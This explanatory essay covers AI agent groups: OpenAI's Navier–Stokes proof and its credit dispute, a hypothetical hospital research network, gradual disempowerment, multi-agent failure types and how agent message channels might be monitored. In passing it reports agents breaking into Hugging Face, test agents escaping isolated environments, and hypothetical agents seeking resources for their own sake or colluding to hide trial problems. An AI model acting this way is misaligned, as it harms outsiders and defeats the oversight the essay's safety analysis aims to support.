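Mathematicians told NPR they believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the problem has "apparently been settled" and calls the institute's review "deliberately unhurried". The institute's prize rules require at least two years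 in print and general acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

People outside OpenAI know less about the Yang–Mills proof. In November, five external physicists on a committee convened by OpenAI confirmed that the proof's Lean code addresses the right problem. They published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they say they don't fully understand.

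This difference between a correct result and a correct explanation would matter to the library network's patients. Suppose the network rightly concludes that a drug prevents strokes but wrongly explains that it does so by lowering blood pressure. A doctor who trusts the explanation may then give the drug to someone with high blood pressure whom it can't help. Medicine has nothing like Lean to check either the conclusion or the explanation.

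### Who found the gap

OpenAI's agents filled a gap in mathematics that people had already identified. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem had allowed an outside force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years showing that a carefully shaped force could make solutions to related equations break down, including, with a colleague, a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction. That left the case with ordinary friction and a completely smooth force.

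Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were working on a related problem. With help from AI, they had proved that a blow-up can occur in a frictionless fluid acted on by an outside force. They published their work hours before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says it started its own work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that later turned out to be about the two men.

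Buckmaster says OpenAI pressed him to accept publication arrangements that he refused and twice asked him to drop Alpöge, who works for a competitor. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the allegations "false and inflammatory" (Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*). OpenAI accepts that the pair were first to the result they published.

The harder dispute is about their drafts, some of which they had kept in Codex. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before publication. At first it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports. That may well be true, but the evidence is inside the company.

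In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, a blow-up with no outside force. Nobody can fully check it until they release a file of numerical data.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. The library network would depend on the answer, because a cardiologist who fears that the network will publish her idea first may keep her data to herself, leaving another gap in the map. Dated records of who contributed what would help, as long as the network's owner can't edit them.

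### Damage to people outside the network

A network can harm people simply because its score doesn't include them. Suppose a hospital laboratory can test 100 blood samples a day and doctors send it 80. The library network books another 30 tests a day to fill gaps in its map. Ten samples are left over every day, and after a month 300 patients are waiting for results while the network's score is improving.

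The network could cause this damage without having a goal of its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also harmed an outsider mainly as a by-product of an assigned test. But such a goal could make the damage harder to stop. If the network came to seek laboratory time for its own sake, it might respond to a booking limit at one hospital by booking more at another.

### Mistakes that a whole group adopts

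More agents make a group more reliable only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 11 reviewers each misjudge one finding in ten. If their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong about once in 3,400 findings. If the reviewers are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong once in ten findings, though their unanimous verdict would look more convincing than a single reviewer's.

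The agents in OpenAI's groups were mostly clones, and Understanding AI warns that such groups may be prone to groupthink. Agents also tend to follow a majority, which makes this worse because a mistake can spread even to agents that wouldn't have made it alone.

This doesn't require a goal either. Using models from several companies would help, although models that learned from the same papers may make the same errors. The hospitals would still need an outside check, such as a new trial, for the most important findings.

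### When institutions no longer need people

A slower kind of harm could affect people who never use the network. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, begin with the reasons why economies, governments and culture serve people as well as they do. One is deliberate control, through votes, laws and choices about what to buy. Another is that institutions need people. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and enough public consent to govern. The argument then goes roughly like this:

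1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more kinds of work, including management and advice.
2. Organisations that replace people do better than those that don't, so others follow, even if their leaders would have preferred to keep their staff.
3. People earn a smaller share of income. Firms then depend less on their spending, and governments depend less on their taxes.
4. Strikes, boycotts and protests lose much of their force. People can still vote, but institutions have less reason to respond, and AI may also shape what voters read and believe.
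5. A loss in one area makes losses elsewhere harder to reverse. People normally use politics to correct the economy, for instance, but wealthy firms that no longer need them can also influence politics.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. As in Critch's production web, competition between organisations is enough to cause this, even if no machine has a goal of its own.

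Being needed protects people because they can refuse to cooperate. If nurses do 90% of a hospital's work, managers have to listen to them because a one-day strike would nearly close it, but if nurses do only 10%, managers can wait. Patients have a similar power over research because a trial can't start until enough of them agree to take part. If the library network could answer most questions from old records and simulated patients, real patients' refusal would matter much less.

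In an online discussion of the paper, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said he doubted this would happen if developers could make each AI system do what they intended at little extra cost. People with loyal AI advisers could see the danger coming, and voters and shareholders could tell their systems to prevent it. This is a strong objection to the claim that the loss would be permanent, but it holds only if people have good advisers early enough and can agree on a limit, which the firms in Critch's story never do.

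Another objection is that people can have influence without doing paid work. Retired people vote, own property and get a lot of attention from governments. But they live in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom expect to retire, so their example doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

The argument also depends on AI replacing people in nearly every important job. If the library network still needs technicians to change its disks, those technicians may gain bargaining power as everything else becomes automatic. A few essential workers could protect their own interests this way, though perhaps not anyone else's.

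An opinion article in Social Europe applies similar reasoning to supervision. Companies give agents more tools and more time because the agents have done well so far. Eventually they use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, because people can't follow what is happening quickly enough. Each step can be sensible, but the people officially in charge may end up understanding too little to change the system's direction.

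### Safeguards for groups of agents

The same article criticises the European Union's AI Act for focusing on individual models rather than on how they affect one another. The Act's main requirements for the most advanced general-purpose models are to evaluate and test each model and to reduce the risks it creates. The article compares this with bank regulation before the financial crisis, when regulators checked individual banks but paid too little attention to how they affected one another. Even sound banks can cause a crash if they all sell the same assets on the same day.

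The criticism of those rules is fair, but the Act also has rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, so a regulator might be able to treat one hospital's network as a single system. That would be harder if 20 hospitals, a search company and three AI companies each owned a part. Shared ownership would also make it harder to decide who should pay for any harm, because courts usually look for one person or company whose action caused it.

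Testing whole groups assumes that the tester knows which agents belong together and that the test group behaves like the real one. Either assumption could be wrong, the second because groups can behave differently as they grow. These tests are also expensive. If OpenAI couldn't afford to compare 1,000 agents with 10,000 on its most famous result, a regulator is unlikely to test thousands of agents routinely.

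*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide what to test for. It distinguishes three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination: agents with compatible goals fail to work together. Two hospitals' agents might each start the same small trial, when one larger trial would have given a clear answer.
- Conflict: agents with different goals harm one another or waste resources. The agents might outbid each other for the same few patients with a rare disease.
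- Collusion: agents cooperate when people need them to compete or to check one another. Two drug companies' agents might learn not to report problems with each other's trials.

It also lists factors that make these failures more likely, including selection pressures and goals or abilities that emerge at the level of the group. The categories are useful because each failure needs a different remedy. A shared list of planned trials, for example, would prevent duplication but could also make collusion easier. But to choose a remedy, the operators have to know what each agent is trying to achieve, and they may still be trying to find that out.

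In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from the possibility that human-level general ability will first appear in a group of narrower agents rather than in one model. They propose that agents trade with one another in a controlled market, fully or partly separated from the ordinary economy. Agents would build up reputations, auditors could inspect their transactions, and the market's rules would make agents bear the cost of harm to others.

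In the laboratory example, suppose a test is worth £50 to the network, but each one delays a patient at a cost of £80. The network books the test if the price is £20, but not if the price also includes the £80. Pricing tests this way works only if someone can put a fair price on the delay. It also assumes that agents can't trade outside the market or escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new name. OpenAI's test agents got out of environments that were supposed to isolate them, so the barriers meant to keep agents inside such a market would need a lot of testing too.

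The same agents' unplanned message board supports DeepMind's advice to give agents open channels that people can monitor, instead of relying on a ban. An open channel lets honest agents report problems and gives investigators a record. But this works only if agents use the channel, their messages remain understandable, and someone reads them.

Reading the messages would be a huge task. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes sent more than eight messages a second. Someone who read one message every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need over 900 working days to read them all. An AI reviewer could do it much faster, but a copy of the agents being checked might miss the same mistakes they did. The hospitals should use a different model for the review and have people read a random sample of the messages.

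### What would decide whether patients gain

For the library network, much depends on who chooses which gaps matter. If the network weighted each question by the number of patients it affects and always chose the higher score, it might never study a rare disease. A question worth 1 bit that concerns 200 patients would score 200, while one worth 0.47 bits that concerns 50,000 would score 23,500. No formula can settle how much a rare disease should count, so patients and doctors should decide that together and publish their reasons.

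| Design choice | Patients are likely to gain if | Patients may lose if |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the measure of a gap | Patients and doctors set it publicly and review it every year | One hospital or supplier can change it alone |
| What the network may acquire | People approve new servers, records and laboratory time, and count the cost to others | The network keeps whatever improves its score |
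| Who can stop it | Each hospital can stop the network's work on its own patients at once | Stopping requires every owner to agree |
| Who can see its results and records | Outsiders can check findings, failures and contributors | The owners publish only the successes |

The right to stop the network would be of little use if the staff had forgotten how to work without it. Each hospital could run one ward without the network for a day every few months, with staff ready to reconnect it if a patient was at risk. If they had to reconnect it within the hour, the hospital would know to train more people before giving the network more tasks.
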